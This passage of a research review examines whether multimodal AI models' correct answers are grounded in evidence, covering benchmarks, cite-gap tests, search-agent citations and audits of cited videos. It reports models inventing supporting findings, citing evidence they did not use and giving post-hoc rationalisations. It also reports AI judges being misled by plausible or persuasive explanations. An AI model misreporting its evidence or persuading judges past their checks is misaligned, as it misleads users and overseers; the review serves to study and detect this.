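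| Kind of concept | Examples | Random AP | InternVL3.5-14B's AP | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive | Colours, edges | 4.0 | 39.2 | 37% |
| Intermediate | Textures, materials, shapes | 1.9 | 17.7 | 16% |
| Object | Objects and their parts | 5.0 | 36.9 | 34% |
| Scene | Actions, spatial relations | 17.7 | 34.2 | 20% |

Scenes get raw scores almost as high as objects do, but much of the scene score comes from the size of the masks. Textures, materials and shapes are the hardest group on both measures.

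The result for primitive concepts is probably too favourable. Existing datasets rarely mark where a colour or an edge is, so Chen and colleagues generated candidate masks with several tools and had three language models vote on them. One of the tools averaged the attention maps of three other multimodal models, and the masks chosen for primitive concepts came more often from attention-based tools. A tested model may therefore score well because its attention resembles that of other models, even if neither matches the relevant part of the image. Still, when people reviewed 500 of the voting results, 79% of their ratings for primitive concepts were favourable, compared with 85% for objects.

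### Attention and the evidence a model used

VIGOR examines a model's internal processing more directly than VISTAQA does, but it is less relevant to whether a correct answer has support, because the model doesn't answer any questions in the main test and GPT-5.4 chose the words. A poor heat map for "belt" shows a weak link between the word and the object, but it doesn't show that the model would have mentioned the belt without seeing it.

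Chen and colleagues partly addressed this by having eight models write their own captions. Average AP rose from 27.9 to 38.8, probably because models tend to mention things they can locate. The ranking stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.86. How well a model's captions matched human-written ones had little to do with how well its attention matched the masks (correlation of 0.18).

The use of attention to extract evidence is also open to question. Chen and colleagues tried two other methods and preferred attention because it matched the masks best. But the masks show what a model *should* use. If a model relies on the wrong part of an image, an accurate method ought to match the masks poorly. The other methods also rank the models differently. Qwen3-VL-2B comes 18th on overall AP with attention but first with GradCAM, which estimates how sensitive an output is to each part of the image.

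Attention to the correct region of an image doesn't guarantee a correct answer, either. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025) measured attention in four older models on questions about text in photographs. The models attended to the correct region about as strongly when their answers were wrong as when they were right.

Medical scans help explain how this can happen. A layer's attention output is a weighted sum,

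output = Σ_j a_j v_j

where a_j is the attention weight on patch j and v_j is the information in that patch, called its value. A heat map shows only the weights. Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Maps*, compared pairs of scans of the same patient, one of them taken with a contrast agent that makes lesions easier to see. They selected questions that a model answered wrongly from the plain scan and correctly from the enhanced one. The attention maps for the two scans were very similar.

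Zhao and colleagues then transferred either the weights or the values from the enhanced scan to the plain one. On liver scans, transferring the weights raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on these questions by 22 percentage points, while transferring the values raised it by 38. Accuracy depended on where the model attended, but more on the information it retrieved from there. A heat map could look equally good for both scans even though only one provided usable evidence.

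Altering the image tests more directly whether a model's answers depend on the evidence in it. *Attend to Evidence* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 questions whose relevant image regions were already marked. Covering those regions cut one model's accuracy from 79.0% to 19.6%, not far above the 12.8% it scored without the image. Covering an area of the same size and shape elsewhere reduced accuracy only to 73.4%. The model's correct answers therefore depended heavily on the marked evidence.

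Hu and colleagues also suppressed the model's attention to the marked regions in a single layer, leaving the image intact. Accuracy fell only to 74.8%, compared with 77.6% when they suppressed the same amount of attention to other regions. This doesn't make attention irrelevant, because information from the evidence can reach the answer through other layers, but a heat map from that layer would have been a poor guide to how much the model needed the evidence.

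## Answers given before the evidence is gathered

In most of the experiments so far, the model had the whole video, transcript or image when it answered. In other settings, evidence arrives in stages or the model has to fetch it, and a log records what the model had at each point. If the model answered before it received a piece of evidence, the answer can't have depended on that evidence. Answering afterward doesn't prove that the model used the evidence, because it may have ignored it.

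### A scene delivered in layers

Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, built a benchmark of 300 questions about 93 scenes. Each scene is an image split into transparent layers. One layer holds the background, and each of the others holds a single object in its original position, so stacking them all reproduces the image. For every question, the researchers marked the layers that a person would need to answer it.

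One question asks what object is to the right of a man taking a selfie and directly in front of a worker on top of a skyscraper. The answer is a red bottle with a black cap. The supporting layers are the worker, the bottle and the man, and the background is unnecessary.

In the simplest schedule, a model receives the full question and then one layer per turn, replying each time. Six other schedules repeat earlier layers, finish with the whole image, put the supporting layers early or late, or also split the question into parts. Only the final reply counts towards accuracy. Teja and colleagues check whether the model gave the correct answer before the supporting layer arrived. They call such an answer "ungrounded correct" and subtract it from accuracy to get grounded accuracy.

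Across eleven open models, accuracy was 40.1% and grounded accuracy was 28.7%, so the models gave nearly three in ten of their correct answers before gathering the evidence for them. Google's Gemini-3.7-Flash had an accuracy of 83.0% but a grounded accuracy of 58.8%. A strong model can therefore also have a large gap between the two measures, partly because it has more correct answers that could be ungrounded.

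These figures come from the text of the paper's appendix, but a table beside that text gives different ones. The next table compares the two versions of the unsupported share of correct answers. Its first four rows cover the open models, and the figures for all schedules and for Gemini follow from the published accuracies.

| Schedule | According to the text | According to the table |
|---|---|---|
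| Full question, layers in a fixed order | 35.2% | 39.3% |
| Full question, supporting layers moved early or late | 28.2% | 29.8% |
| Question parts and layers arriving together | 15.3% | 36.2% |
| All seven schedules | 28% | 36% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash, all schedules | 29% | 24% |

The accuracies in the text fit the paper's main results better than those in the appendix table. Gemini's main results average exactly 83.0% over the seven schedules, whereas the appendix table has 83.5%. But this check can't show which version of the unsupported shares is right.

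The disagreement matters most for the third row. Teja and colleagues conclude from the 15.3% that it helps to pair evidence with the part of the question that needs it. Most of that benefit disappears in the table's version. Even the lower figure wouldn't establish the conclusion, because this group also includes a schedule that deliberately pairs each part of the question with the wrong layers. A model that has received only part of the question also has less to guess from.

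The second row combines two schedules that should produce very different results. A model has few opportunities to answer before seeing the supporting layers if they come straight after the question, but several if they come last. Reporting the two schedules separately would show how much of the unsupported share depends on the opportunity to answer early.

### What an early answer can rest on

An early answer may still be a reasonable inference. Suppose the layers of the skyscraper scene arrive in numerical order (background, worker, bottle, man). After the third layer, a model can see a bottle directly in front of the worker, so "a red bottle" is a sensible answer even though the man taking the selfie hasn't appeared. Whether this counts as early is unclear, because the published definition refers to "the layer supporting" an answer and many questions need several layers.

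Other questions have answers that a model could guess from the wording. One asks what natural landscape rises behind some barns in the distance, and a model could give the correct answer, a mountain range, before receiving any layer. This guess and the earlier answer may both count as unsupported, but only the earlier answer draws on the scene.

The instructions also encourage early answers. They tell the model to answer "as soon as the information allows it" and to keep answering on later turns. The only alternative is to ask a clarifying question when the request is too vague to answer. In the schedules that start with the full question, the request is already clear and only the picture is missing. An explicit option to wait, like the abstention prompts in EviDial, might considerably reduce early answers.

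The graded reply also comes after all the layers have arrived. A model might guess "mountain range" on the first turn, see the mountains on the second and repeat its answer with good reason, yet that answer would still count as unsupported. This is especially likely in the schedule that ends with the whole image. The open models' accuracy was 65.9% on that schedule and 31.6% on the same schedule without the whole image, so the final image clearly affected many answers. As in the Mirage study, answering correctly without the evidence doesn't show that the model ignored the evidence once it arrived.

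Teja and colleagues also tested citations directly, by showing the models the whole image and its layers and asking which layers they had used. The open models answered 58.7% of questions correctly and cited exactly the right layers on 14.1%. They did both on 9.0%, close to the 8.3% expected if the two were unrelated. Gemini did both on 47.4%. Its citation errors were mostly omissions, since 97% of the layers it cited were correct but it missed about a quarter of the required ones.

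### One prompt, two hidden worlds

*Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) separates lucky answers from supported ones more cleanly. The study uses text and a lookup tool, with no images. Each task shows a small table of candidates with one value missing and asks whether exactly one candidate qualifies. The model may make one call to fetch the missing value. The instructions say that a missing value is unknown, not false.

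In one task, a candidate needs three "yes" entries to qualify. Lucas has all three, while Emma has two and her third entry is missing. Bronder completes the task in two ways, and the model can't tell the two apart unless it makes the call.

| Emma's missing entry | Correct answer | If the model says "Lucas" without checking |
|---|---|---|
| No | Lucas | Right by luck |
| Yes | Not established, because two people qualify | Wrong |

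The model, Qwen3-32B, wrote that a "yes" for Emma would produce two qualifiers. It then did not count her because it couldn't confirm the entry, and answered "Lucas".

Bronder's program detects such answers without knowing the hidden value. It tries every value the missing entry could take and computes the correct answer for each. If the answers differ, the evidence is necessary, and any reply that names a candidate without it is unsupported. The program can list every possible completion of a small table, so it avoids the ambiguity about partial evidence that arises in the layered scenes.

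The first experiment had 64 cases in which the missing entry mattered.

| What the model did | Cases | Right | Supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched the entry | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Named a candidate without fetching it | 21 | 11 | 0 |
| Answered "not established" without fetching it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 64 | 54 | 43 |

Accuracy was 84%, but only 67% of answers had support. A rating-only evaluation would have identified the ten wrong answers but not the eleven lucky ones, which were correct but unsupported. When the two hidden worlds are equally common, there should be about as many lucky answers as wrong ones, so an evaluator could estimate the number of lucky answers from the number of errors. Ordinary benchmarks don't allow this estimate because each item has only one hidden answer, and a shared prior may favour it.

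It is less clear whether the two "not established" replies were supported. Bronder counts them as supported, but if the missing entry had been "no", the correct answer would have been a name. The replies look supported only if "not established" means "I can't tell from what I have". If it is a claim about the completed table, they look wrong or lucky. The study doesn't test whether evidence can change a model's answer from "not established" to a name.

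An automatic check then fetched the missing entry for each of the 21 unsupported answers and asked the model to answer again. The model corrected the ten wrong answers and kept the eleven that had been correct by luck, which now had support. All 64 answers were then both correct and supported. In 32 control cases where the table already contained enough information, every answer stayed correct.

The improvement might have come from having a second chance to answer rather than from the evidence, so Bronder ran a larger experiment to separate the two. Qwen gave unsupported answers in 33 of 512 first responses. Bronder restarted each of those conversations from the unsupported answer three times, supplying a different lookup result each time. The results were the same length and differed in one character, a code that stood for either a value or no information.

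| Lookup result | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the answer | Withdrew it in 33 of 33 cases |
| Evidence for the answer | Kept it in 33 of 33 cases |
| No information | Kept it in 33 of 33 cases |

So the model changed its answers because of the evidence, since another turn without evidence did not change them. Bronder also varied which letters stood for which values, so the model can't have withdrawn its answer whenever it saw a particular letter.

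The rate of unsupported answers is much less stable than their response to evidence. It was 33% in the first experiment and 6% in the larger one. Of the 31 prompts that produced an unsupported answer in the larger experiment, 29 did so in only one of two attempts. A second model, Google's Gemma 4, fetched the entry all 512 times. That is a good result on these tasks, but Gemma may call the tool whether or not it needs to. None of its tasks had a complete table, so they can't rule this out.

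### Citing an image, finding the right one and answering correctly

A search agent is a model that looks for information over several steps, choosing its own queries and opening pages and images. In *WeAgent-MMSearch*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such agents on 150 questions whose answers depend on a particular image the agent has to find. In one, the agent must identify an immunologist from a description, find an article they wrote in 2003, and report the colour of part of a diagram. The researchers keep a copy of the target image for grading.

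They report three rates besides accuracy:

Cite = responses that cite a retrieved image ÷ all responses

Match = responses that cite the target image ÷ responses that cite an image

Match+Acc = correct responses that cite the target image ÷ responses that cite it

A model judge decides whether the cited image matches the target. The rates have different denominators, so for easier comparison the table gives approximate counts calculated from them. The counts are for Liu and colleagues' own agent after training on examples of successful searches, and again after further reinforcement learning.

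| Responses out of 150 | After training on examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36 | 45 |
| Cited a retrieved image | 21 | 31 |
| Cited the target image | 10 | 27 |
| Cited the target image and answered correctly | 7 | 21 |

The final agent's Match+Acc of 77.8% is based on only 27 of 150 responses, and about 24 of the 45 correct answers didn't cite the target image. Reinforcement learning did triple the number of correct answers that cited it, even though it rewarded only correctness and format.

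A missing citation is weak evidence that the agent didn't use the image, because the instructions are only to "prefer" a reply with supporting images. The uncited answers probably didn't come from memory either, because the model Liu and colleagues used to build the agent got none of the questions right without searching.

Another experiment suggests that the agent used images it didn't cite. Liu and colleagues let it search as before but removed the retrieved images from later turns. Accuracy fell from 30.2% to 10.4%, a net loss of about 30 correct answers. At most 25 of the original correct answers cited any image, so at least about five of the lost answers cited none. Those losses could also have occurred because removing the images disrupted the search in other ways.

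An agent can also find the right image and still answer incorrectly. Six of the 27 responses that cited the target gave a wrong final answer, apparently because the agent misread the image or drew the wrong conclusion from it.

### How much of the evidence a response states

One image can settle the colour of a diagram, but scientific conclusions often depend on several results. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-MMR*, wrote 235 questions about research papers, with an average of nine figure panels each. Experts marked the relevant part of each figure and put the evidence into short statements. For each response,

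evidence coverage = required evidence statements that the response expresses ÷ all required evidence statements

A model judge checks each statement by meaning. On 1,253 of these decisions, it agreed with the human verdict 85% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy | Average coverage | Accuracy when coverage is below 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 67.7% | 58.5% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.9% | 59.3% | 28.3% |
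| MiniMax-M3 | 45.5% | 61.5% | 15.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 26.8% | 41.8% | 11.4% |
| All eight models | 46.1% | 51.1% | 25.1% |

Li and colleagues' main finding is that accuracy exceeds complete recovery of the evidence by more than 20 points, yet average coverage is higher than average accuracy. These results are consistent because a response that states half the evidence adds to average coverage but doesn't count as a complete recovery.

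According to the published figures, the eight models gave about 866 correct answers out of 1,880. About 347 of these (40%) stated at least four fifths of the required evidence, while 122 (14%) stated less than one fifth. The share of correct answers that lack adequate support is therefore 14% if an evaluator requires at least one fifth of the evidence, and 60% if the evaluator requires at least four fifths.

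Low coverage can come from a terse response as well as from missing evidence. GPT-5.5 was right about half the time even when it stated almost none of the evidence, and it may have used results it didn't mention. But the models could answer many questions without the figures, since their accuracy was 38.7% with only the captions. Letting agents crop and enlarge the figures raised average accuracy by 4.5 points, yet Intern-S2 became more accurate while stating less evidence.

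Li and colleagues also gave the models the experts' evidence statements in writing. Average accuracy rose to 73.5%, but was only 54.8% on the hardest questions. Of the 1,014 answers that were wrong with the figures alone, 142 were still wrong when the models received the written evidence or the cropping tool, and also stated less than four fifths of the written evidence. In one case, the model used a single equality from the supplied evidence and left out the other constraints.

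Fetching evidence had a similarly limited effect. Li and colleagues examined responses that had been wrong and poorly supported before the model used the cropping tool. When the model cropped at least four of the regions experts marked, it corrected 12 of 31 answers. When its crops matched none of them, it still corrected 21 of 105. A second attempt can therefore fix some answers without the marked evidence, and most answers stayed wrong even when the model enlarged several of the right regions. Bronder's model always used what it fetched, but its evidence was a single value with an obvious consequence.

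### Claims that the cited video doesn't support

Citations can also be wrong in a product that people use for search. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro 2,109 medical, economic and general questions. The model searches YouTube and cites videos for its claims. They collected 11,943 claims that each cited one video. Three model judges then compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date.

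The share of claims that lacked support varied by judge and subject. Two judges put it at 3.7% to 6.5%, while GPT-5.2 put it at 12.2% to 18.7%. Most of the claims that GPT-5.2 rejected were overstatements. The other two judges mostly objected to specific details that the video didn't contain. All three found relatively few outright contradictions.

According to one video about a childhood eye cancer, about 40% of cases come from a faulty gene, which can be inherited or acquired. Gemini's answer attributed about 40% of cases to a mutation passed down by a parent. According to another video, 19% of autistic people in a study belonged to a particular group, but Gemini gave the figure as 14%. A reader would have to find the right moment in each video to notice the error.

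Some claims may have had support that the judges couldn't see, such as a number on a slide. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello therefore gave one judge access to the videos for 997 claims, about half of which had previously been judged unsupported. The net increase in supported claims was about 125, roughly a quarter of the number previously judged unsupported, so most of those claims still lacked support when the judge could use the video.

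This audit checks whether a citation supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so its rates don't measure how many correct answers lack support. A claim can be accurate and cite a video that never mentions it. The researchers saw only the finished response, so they couldn't tell whether Gemini retrieved an irrelevant video or misreported a relevant one.

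## Whether an explanation can certify an answer

An evaluator who has only a finished response can ask the model to explain its answer, then grade the explanation. This can expose lucky guesses that rating-only scoring misses, but only if the grader can tell true reasons from false ones, because language models can write plausible reasons for almost any answer.

### How explanations change a judge's verdict

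Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They had GPT-5.4 mini answer 180 questions about medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. It got 84 right and 96 wrong. Fourteen multimodal models then judged every answer against the image, without a reference answer, on a four-point scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The two lower ratings counted as rejecting the answer.

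The image, question and answer stayed the same while the explanation varied. The study's two main measures are the Correct Rejection Rate (CRR), the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects, and the Incorrect Rejection Rate (IRR), the share of right answers it rejects. A good judge has a high CRR and a low IRR. The table gives averages over the 14 judges.

| Explanation shown with the answer | CRR | IRR |
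|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification, written after the answer | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, written together with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument, using one of 41 techniques | 29.9% | 12.6% |
| Empty phrases about examining the image carefully | 45.5% | 25.1% |
| Reasoning taken from a different question | 74.5% | 54.0% |

Adding a plain justification raised the share of wrong answers the judges accepted from 58% to 70%. Arguments that used techniques such as flattery or threats had no more effect than the plain version. CRR fell most for the eight open models, by about 20 points. It fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six closed models, while the other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with a justification than without one.

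The judges' overall accuracy fell only from 58.3% to about 56.5%, because they also rejected fewer right answers. Cai and colleagues separate the two effects with signal detection theory:

d′ = z(CRR) − z(IRR)

c = ½[z(CRR) + z(IRR)]

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and higher rates become positive. d′ measures how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones, and c measures its tendency to reject answers, whether right or wrong. Plausible explanations lowered c by about 0.4 on average, which means judges accepted answers more readily, but had no clear effect on d′.

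An evaluator who relied on these judges would overrate GPT-5.4 mini. It got 47% of the questions right, but the average judge accepted about two thirds of its answers without explanations and 78% with plain justifications. Acceptance is also weak evidence that any single answer is right, since only 54% of the accepted answers were right without explanations and 52% with them.

The last two rows of the table help explain the effect. Adding empty phrases had little effect on the verdicts, so extra text alone isn't enough to persuade a judge. But when the reasoning came from a different question, the judges rejected 54% of the right answers, even though the image still supported them. Their verdicts evidently depended a lot on whether the text fitted the answer.

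The task was hard for the judges because they could answer only 52% of these questions correctly themselves, and Cai and colleagues ran them with as little reasoning as the settings allowed. Being able to solve a question partly protects a judge from persuasive arguments. On 70 easier questions, which the judges answered with 93% accuracy, such arguments lowered the CRR only from 84% to about 77%.

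### A red box around the wrong object

Cai and colleagues tested whether marking the evidence helps a judge, using 120 questions about everyday scenes, each with one right and one wrong answer. They drew a red box around whatever object the answer named and described the box in the prompt as candidate visual evidence. The last column of the table is calculated from the published averages for 12 judges.

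| Shown with the answer | CRR | IRR | Accepted answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 13.7% | 76% |
| Plain justification | 57.5% | 4.0% | 69% |
| Plain justification and red box | 50.3% | 3.6% | 66% |

The box misled the judges further. It was accurate in every case, but it only confirmed that the named object was in the picture. Suppose a question asks what is standing on a chair, and the wrong answer is a lamp that is actually on the table. A box around the lamp shows that the picture contains a lamp, but not that the lamp is on the chair. Cai and colleagues didn't test the box without the justification, so the effect of the box alone is unknown.

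Giving the judge the reference answer makes it harder to fool, but its grade may then partly repeat the answer score, as in MM-OCEAN. *OmniOPSD*, a 2026 study of emotion recognition, examined a judge's grades for individual reasoning steps. The judge marked 94.1% of the steps correct when it considered the final prediction correct, but only 35.3% when it considered the prediction wrong. In 39% of the responses with predictions it considered wrong, it failed every step. Wrong predictions probably come from worse reasoning, but *OmniOPSD* acknowledges that the grades partly reflect agreement with the reference label.

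### Errors behind correct answers

People can also check explanations by hand. *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4V on 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model scored 81.6%, about the same as physicians working without reference materials (77.8%). It also had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and reason step by step, in three separate sections. A physician from the relevant specialty, who could consult the journal's own explanation, graded each section.

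Among GPT-4V's correct answers, 35.5% had a flaw in at least one section of the explanation. Flaws were most common in the description of the image (27.2%), followed by the reasoning (12.4%) and the recalled knowledge (8.9%). In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, came from the same disease.

These rates depend on who does the checking. When additional physicians graded 34 of the cases, they agreed only moderately about the image descriptions (Cohen's kappa 0.47). Across specialties, physicians who answered more of the quizzes correctly also reported more flaws, so those who scored lower may have missed some.

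Kanade and Ganu (2025) found a similar pattern in *Do You See Me*. They gave models 150 visual puzzles from logic tests and marked the errors in Claude Sonnet-3.5's written reasoning by hand. The model solved 41% of the puzzles, or about 62. Of these correct responses, 29.0% (about 18) contained a perception error, and only 54.8% (about 34) were free of perception, reasoning and arithmetic errors.

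Luck may explain many of the other 28. If every puzzle had four options, about 29 of the 62 correct answers would be due to chance under the formula for blind guessing. Because the sample is small, the true rate of perception errors could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 41%.

Newer audits check individual claims. In *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models that decide whether a picture with text, such as a meme, is harmful and explain why. A language model split each explanation into small claims about the image, and a verifier checked them. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B simply reasoned before answering, the image supported 73% to 81% of its claims, depending on the dataset.

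More elaborate methods, such as letting the model zoom in on details, often made the verdicts more accurate. But in 41 of the 47 main-result comparisons where accuracy rose, the share of supported claims fell. Some of these falls were tiny, but in one of the larger ones, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 72.6% while the share of supported claims dropped from 69.1% to 59.1%. These averages include wrong verdicts, so they don't measure the share of unsupported claims behind correct ones. Wang and colleagues also found cases in which a model correctly classified a picture as harmful and described it accurately, but gave the wrong reason for the harm.

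Checking the claims in an explanation can't reveal what it leaves out. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) examined models' explanations of 200 multimodal scenarios and found omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of them, more than any other kind of error. Human readers also found omissions the hardest errors to detect. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compared models' reasoning with a list of reference steps. All 20 models did better on the accuracy of the steps they gave than on covering the whole list.

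An error in an explanation doesn't necessarily undermine the answer, either. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps in text-only reasoning served as premises for the final answer and found that about 89% of the incorrect steps did not. This figure comes from two models' labels, not from an experiment that changed the steps, but it suggests that much of what a model writes has little to do with its conclusion.

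### Reasons written after the decision

Even an explanation without errors may be a post-rationalisation, written to support an answer that the model already had.

Models can also invent the support, as in the Mirage study. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) describes models doing the same when they answer medical questions correctly. In *Trick-or-Treat* (2026), researchers paired clinical photographs with X-rays that didn't match them. Three leading models then reported findings that weren't in the photographs but fitted the diagnosis suggested by the X-ray.

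An experimenter can test whether an answer depends on its cited evidence by removing that evidence. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy (2026) did this in *Does the Model Use What It Cites?* They trained small video models to answer questions in written steps, each citing a moment in the video and a box around something in the frame. They then blacked out the boxes the model had cited and asked the question again. As a control, they blacked out boxes of the same size elsewhere in the same frames. The "cite gap" is the difference between the two conditions in the share of correct answers that became wrong.

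| Videos | What the researchers blacked out | Correct answers that became wrong | With control boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVRER (computer-generated collisions) | Cited boxes | 9.7% | 4.5% |
| NExT-QA (real videos) | Cited boxes | 2.3% | 2.1% |
| NExT-QA (real videos) | Named objects in every frame, plus cited boxes | 10.2% | 5.5% |

On the real videos, blacking out the cited boxes made almost no more difference than blacking out random ones. Yet the citations would have passed an ordinary check. In 60% to 62% of the steps tested, the cited box closely matched an object detector's position for the named object, compared with 17% to 19% for random boxes of the same size. A manual check found the box on the object in 52% of steps.

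The models may not have used the cited boxes, or they may have used the same object in another frame. The objects were visible in about 14 of the 16 frames, but a citation covered only two. The last row supports the second explanation, because removing the objects throughout the video had a much larger effect. Even then, most answers did not change, and 71% of correct answers stayed the same when the video was completely black. Four fifths of the NExT-QA items were wrong options that the model only had to reject, which is often possible without the video.

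The training examples for NExT-QA may have encouraged this sort of citation. A larger model wrote the example steps after being told the right answer, and the researchers attached the same steps to both a right option and a wrong one. The steps therefore couldn't determine whether the final answer should be yes or no. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy accept that this training would predict the small gap, but they argue that checking the boxes alone would have missed it.

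Even a large cite gap can show only that an answer depends on the pixels an explanation cites, not that the explanation helped produce the answer. On CLEVRER, models trained without written steps also depended on the relevant regions. Testing whether an explanation helped would require changing a written step and seeing whether the answer changes, which this study didn't do.

The test is easier to interpret when the evidence appears only once. In *Look at Where You Think* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell to 37.0% when a mask covered the relevant region of a still image, compared with 59.2% when the mask covered an equal area elsewhere. The gap was widest on questions about a single small object.

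### Making a judge look first

A judge might be harder to mislead if it examined the image before it considered the explanation. Cai and colleagues tested a simple version of this by telling judges to work out their own answer first. This raised the rejection of wrong answers by 13% in relative terms, and telling judges to be conservative raised it by 25%. The effects varied, and the conservative instruction made one judge slightly worse.

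Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) developed the idea further in *MJ1*, a judge that compares two responses to the same prompt. It must first describe the images, then list the claims in each response, check those claims against its descriptions, and assess both responses on set criteria before giving scores. The order matters because models tend to pay less attention to an image as they generate more text. A judge that gives its verdict after a long discussion may barely be using the image.

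Without any training, this procedure raised the base model's accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on judging image edits, and from 53.4% to 55.1% on judging answers to visual reasoning questions. With 500 comparisons per task, chance could account for gains of this size. After training, MJ1 reached 77.0% on the full benchmark, compared with 58.5% for the base model and 76.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. That is impressive for a model that uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time, though Gemini 3 Pro remained ahead on visual reasoning, at 79.5% to 76.4%. Kumar and colleagues didn't train a second judge on the same data without the observation steps, so it is unclear how much of MJ1's improvement came from those steps.

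They also tested whether the procedure made the judge use the images. They gave the untrained model the right images, images from other items, or a blank grey square. Accuracy fell close to chance with either the wrong images or the blank square. They then swapped the two responses, along with the references to them in the judge's notes, and checked whether its preference swapped too. It swapped most reliably with the right images, less reliably with the blank square, and least reliably with the wrong images. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a judge given the wrong image describes it accurately, and that this description then conflicts with the claims it has to check.

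This is good evidence that the observations carry information from the image. The evidence is weaker for image editing, where the responses are pictures and a judge without them has almost nothing to compare. The published check also doesn't cover the trained version of MJ1. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could learn "consistency theater", producing notes that agree with each other but aren't based on the image. They think this would be difficult but don't rule it out.

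### What a judge would need to see

MJ1 has both responses in its prompt when it describes the images, so a plausible claim could still influence the description. A stricter procedure would give the judge only the image and the question, record its observations and its own answer, and then reveal the response. The judge would also need the exact location of the cited evidence within the full image, and would have to check that this evidence answers the question, since the red boxes showed that the existence of a named object means little. The judge shouldn't know the reference answer when it grades the explanation.

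Even a perfect judge couldn't tell from the response alone whether the answer depended on the cited evidence. The judge would need to see how the model answers when that evidence is removed wherever it appears and, as a control, when an equal amount of irrelevant material is removed instead. *Evidence-RL* (2026) uses a similar comparison in training. It rewards correct answers that lose more support when a program neutralises the relevant object than when it neutralises matched regions elsewhere.

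A stronger test would change the evidence so that a different answer became correct, as VisualFLIP does. For the young man in the MM-OCEAN clip, changing only his gaze might leave Gemini 3 Flash's extraversion rating at "low", because the model also cited his voice and his few gestures. An experimenter would have to make him sound lively, gesture freely and look at the camera, without changing his face, clothes or words. If the model still answered "low", its rating didn't depend on the reasons it gave.
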